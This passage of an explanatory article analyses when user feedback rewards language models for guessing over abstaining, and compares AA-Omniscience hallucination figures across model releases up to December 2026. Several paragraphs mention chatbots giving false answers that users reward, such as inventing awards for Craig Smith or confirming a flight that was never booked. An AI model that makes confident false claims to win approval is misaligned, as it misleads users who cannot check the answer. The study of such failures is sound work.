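For most questions there is no such list, and the value of feedback depends partly on how many errors users catch. Suppose they give one point to every answer they take to be right, take away k points when they catch an error, and give nothing for "I don't know". If they catch a share d of the errors, an answer with probability p of being right earns on average

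p + (1 − p) × (1 − d − d × k)

This is above zero, so that guessing is better than abstaining, if

p > 1 − 1 / (d × (1 + k))

When users catch every error, d is 1 and the threshold is the same as in an exam with penalties, which is 75% for a penalty of 3. If users catch half the errors, the threshold drops to 50%. If they catch fewer than a quarter, even an answer that is certain to be wrong earns more on average than "I don't know".

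Users therefore need some way to check the answer. A programmer can run the code, and Craig Smith could see that ChatGPT had invented awards for him because he knew which ones he had won. Most other readers would have had no reason to doubt them. People often consult a chatbot because they don't know the answer, so their approval tends to be the weakest evidence of accuracy on the questions where they most need an accurate answer.

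Users also have to notice the error before they give feedback. The customer whose flight was never booked will find out eventually, but a thumbs-up given right after the conversation will already have rewarded the false confirmation. Composer's users usually respond within an hour, and they may have run the code by then. Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to become less frequent but clearer as agents take on longer tasks, because users will judge a finished result. OpenAI said after the GPT-4o update that it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That helps only if people eventually learn the truth, and someone may stay satisfied for years after a chatbot confirms their mistaken belief.

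Finally, the reward has to measure correctness separately from satisfaction. A thumbs-down may mean that an answer was false, slow or unwelcome, and a dissatisfied message to Composer is similarly ambiguous. A specific report of a factual error is much more informative. OpenAI already tests new models on prompts for which users have reported such errors. The reports can be wrong, so a developer would still need to check them before using them as rewards, for example by phoning the museum to confirm its opening hours.

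## Measured hallucination from one model release to the next

If feedback makes models more truthful, the effect should eventually show up in released models. Checking this requires asking the same questions of models from different dates and companies. *HalluHard* compared models with and without search at about the same time. The company Artificial Analysis has run its AA-Omniscience test on new releases since November 2025.

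### What AA-Omniscience counts

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of 6,000 short questions on 42 topics in areas such as law, health, business and software. A program wrote the questions from authoritative sources, and the researchers used leading models' results to keep the set difficult. The questions are meant for experts, so a model will probably make many more mistakes on them than in everyday use.

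The models have no search or other tools. Their instructions are to answer only if confident, because abstaining is better than being wrong. A second model grades each answer against a reference answer. For a question that asks for the energy content of coal coke to one decimal place, "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct and "28.0" is incorrect. A reply such as "I'm not certain" counts as not attempted.

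If c, p, i and a are the numbers of correct, partially correct, incorrect and unattempted questions, the three published figures are

accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

net score = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

The hallucination rate excludes correct answers from its denominator, so it measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give the right one. This is very different from how often its answers are wrong.

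The net score subtracts a point for each wrong answer and gives nothing for abstaining. By Kalai and colleagues' reasoning about exam scoring, a one-point penalty makes a guess worthwhile when it is more than 50% likely to be right. A model that refused every question would score zero, which would have ranked it fourth among the first 36 models tested.

### A high rate with few wrong answers

In December 2026, the top model on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* was Claude Fable 5.2, with an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) dates its release to 9 November. The difference between the two figures is the share of questions it got wrong, about 12%. It failed to give a correct answer to 21% of the questions, so its hallucination rate is 12/21, or about 57%. (Rounding in the published figures means that the true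 rate could be anywhere from 51% to 63%.)

Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, at its medium reasoning setting. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reports that at the high setting its accuracy was 58%, its hallucination rate 11% and its net score 54. The article also reports a hallucination rate of 50% and a net score of 48 for Claude Opus 5.5, which imply an accuracy of about 65%. The table converts these results into rounded numbers per 100 questions.

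| Model | Right | Wrong | Partly right or abstained | Hallucination rate | Wrong, as a share of right and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79 | 12 | 9 | 57% | 13% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 58 | 5 | 37 | 11% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 17 | 17 | 50% | 21% |

Fable has a higher hallucination rate than Opus but gives fewer wrong answers, so ranking models by the rate alone can put them in the wrong order. The rate can also exaggerate a real difference. Fable's rate is about five times Carbon's, but Fable gives only two to three times as many wrong answers.

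A model's hallucination rate can rise when it learns something. Suppose Fable learned the answers to five of the nine questions that it had answered only partly or not at all. It would then get 84 right and still get 12 wrong, so its hallucination rate would rise from 57% to 75%. This can affect rankings because Artificial Analysis now gives accuracy a weight of 10% and the hallucination rate a weight of 5% in its overall index of model ability. Learning the five answers would lower this test's contribution to Fable's index score from 10.0 points to 9.7.

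Accuracy alone is no better as a measure. In March 2026, Gemini 3 Pro had the highest accuracy of any model, 56%, but gave wrong answers to 40% of the questions. GLM-5 answered only 27% correctly but gave fewer wrong answers than Gemini, 25%.

Whether Fable or Carbon is the better choice depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. If each wrong answer loses one point, Fable scores 67 and Carbon 54. If it loses three, Fable scores about 43 and Carbon about 44, and with any larger penalty Carbon is clearly ahead. Someone who can easily check the answers might prefer Fable, while someone who would act on them unchecked might prefer Carbon. The headline of Martindale (2026), *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model*, calls Carbon "the least likely to hallucinate", but Artificial Analysis had just ranked it second even on hallucination rate, behind Google's own Gemini 4 Argon.

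### The leading scores since November 2025

The table shows the top of the ranking over about a year. It cannot be read as a single series because the questions changed in October 2026.

| Date | Version | Leading model | Net score | Right | Wrong | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 November 2025 | 1 | Claude 4.1 Opus | 5 | 36% | 31% | 48% |
| Early March 2026 | 1 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 33 | 55% | 22% | 50% |
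| 30 September 2026 | 1 | GPT-6 Astra (max) | 43 | 63% | 19% | 51% |
| 28 October 2026 | 1.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 54 | 58% | 5% | 11% |
| December 2026 | 1.1 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 67 | 79% | 12% | 57% |

When the test began, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) reported that all but three models gave more wrong answers than right ones. Later that month, Gemini 3 Pro took the lead with a score of 13, mainly because it was more accurate, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. In late April, *AA-Omniscience* ranked Gemini 3.1 Pro first with 33, ahead of Claude Opus 4.7 with 26 and GPT-5.5 with 20. By early September, GPT-6 Astra led Artificial Analysis' ranking with 44 at its high setting, one point more than at its max setting.

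On version 1, the leading model's net score rose by 38 points between November and September. About 27 of those points came from more right answers and the rest from fewer wrong ones. The leaders' hallucination rate changed little, from 48% to 51%, so they guessed about as often as before when they lacked an answer.

Some models had low hallucination rates throughout the period, but they were not always useful models. In early September, MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate, 1%, but it is a very small model that could not have answered many of the questions correctly.

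Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced version 1.1 on 27 October. It removed the questions it had published and those that had become too easy, added new ones, and revised others that were ambiguous or wrong. The new set has 3,000 questions, and most models score lower on it.

Changing the questions can considerably change a model's measured hallucination rate. On version 1, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reported an accuracy of 50%, a hallucination rate of 15% and a net score of 42 for Gemini 4 Argon. On version 1.1, four weeks later, the same release had an accuracy of 48%, a hallucination rate of 4% and a net score of 46. Its wrong answers fell from about 7.5% of the questions to 2%. GPT-6 Astra's hallucination rate fell only from 51% to 50%. One possible explanation is that a cautious model makes few real mistakes, so faulty questions account for a large share of its recorded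 errors. Correcting those questions would then lower Argon's hallucination rate much more than that of a model that guesses freely.

The change from version 1 to version 1.1 of the questions makes the latest improvement harder to judge. In early September, Claude Fable 5.1 was right on 67% of the version 1 questions and wrong on about 24%. Fable 5.2 was right on 79% of the version 1.1 questions and wrong on 12%. The rise in accuracy is probably real, since the new questions are harder for most models, but corrections to the questions may account for some of the fall in wrong answers.

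Even if developers trained their models on the questions that Artificial Analysis published, this explains very little of the trend. When the company launched version 1.1, it compared 86 models' scores on public and private questions and found an average difference of only 0.2 points.

### Successive models from one developer

The leading models come from three companies, so comparing them doesn't show what changed between one company's releases. In early March 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* had results for several generations of OpenAI models on version 1. The wrong-answer figures in this table are derived from the other two figures.

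| Model | Right | Wrong | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 35% | 45% | 69% |
| o3 | 38% | 54% | 87% |
| GPT-5 (high) | 41% | 49% | 82% |
| GPT-5.1 (high) | 38% | 32% | 51% |
| GPT-5.2 (xhigh) | 44% | 45% | 80% |

Later releases are not always more cautious about answering. Wrong answers became more common from o1 to o3, as they had in OpenAI's own tests. They fell steeply with GPT-5.1 and rose again with GPT-5.2, although GPT-5.2 had more knowledge than any of the others.

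OpenAI's system cards give hallucinations as a share of all questions. With Artificial Analysis' denominator, the rate on SimpleQA would fall from about 100% for o3 to 89% for GPT-5 thinking, and from 99% for o4-mini to 33% for GPT-5 thinking mini. By either measure, the rate fell far more between the two smaller models.

OpenAI later tested GPT-6 Astra on conversations where users had reported errors. The results cannot be added to this series because the test uses different questions and OpenAI deliberately chose cases in which earlier models had failed.

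### What could explain the trend?

A developer makes many changes between two releases, and a single score can't separate their effects. But the details of the test rule out some explanations or make them less likely.

The models had no tools, so none of the improvement came from search. It must have come from what the models had learned and how they reasoned before answering. More recent training data can explain only a little of the progress on version 1, since fewer than 2% of its questions depended on information that first appeared in 2025.

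Size probably explains part of the rise in accuracy. When Artificial Analysis launched the benchmark, it found that larger open models tended to answer more questions correctly but weren't always more reliable. Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters, had a better net score than larger versions of Kimi K2 because it guessed less. The models compared come from different companies, so training may matter as much as size.

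Google's releases are a clearer example of a change in abstention. Accuracy stayed almost the same from Gemini 3 Pro (55.9%) to Gemini 3.1 Pro (55.3%), while the hallucination rate fell from 90.9% to 49.9%. The newer model had learned to abstain more often when it would have been wrong, so wrong answers fell from 40% of all questions to 22% and the net score rose from 16 to 33.

The Qwen3 model trained with an all-or-nothing reward changed in much the same way, so a reward for avoiding false claims could have produced Google's result. But supervised fine-tuning on examples of good refusals could also have produced it, and we can't tell from the scores which explanation is right.

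Google's next models also show that caution and knowledge can change independently. On version 1, Argon was about five points less accurate than Gemini 3.1 Pro, but its hallucination rate was less than a third as high. On version 1.1, Carbon was ten points more accurate than Argon, but its hallucination rate was 11%, compared with Argon's 4%.

In these results, the comparison between different reasoning settings of the same model is the closest to a controlled one, because the developer has not retrained the model between settings.

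| Model and setting | Right | Wrong | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, medium | 38% | 38% | 61% |
| GPT-5.2, xhigh | 44% | 45% | 80% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, no reasoning | 45% | 42% | 76% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, max | 46% | 33% | 61% |

With more reasoning, GPT-5.2 gave more right answers and more wrong ones, while Claude gave about as many right answers as it did with less reasoning and far fewer wrong ones. Changing the reasoning setting alone can therefore raise or lower the hallucination rate by 15 to 20 points, without any new feedback from the world. Some of the apparent change between releases must come from this setting, since Artificial Analysis tested GPT-5.1 at "high" and GPT-5.2 at "xhigh". At its medium setting, GPT-5.2 was as accurate as GPT-5.1 and its hallucination rate was about nine points higher, compared with 28 points higher in the earlier table.

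Model rankings may also have contributed, as Kalai and colleagues' argument about popular tests suggests. By March 2026, Artificial Analysis had included AA-Omniscience in its main index, which gave developers who wanted a high ranking a reason to train models to abstain. The timing fits the fall in Google's rates but is not evidence that Google responded to the index.

OpenAI said it aimed to reduce hallucination in GPT-5, so some of the improvement was probably deliberate, but that doesn't show which part of the training worked. To find out, a developer would have to train two copies of a model that differed only in, say, whether users' corrections counted towards the reward, and then give both the same factual questions. Cursor's A/B test of Composer was close to this design but did not measure false statements. The experiments with Qwen3 and Llama measured them, but used small models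 and rewards from automatic checkers instead of users.
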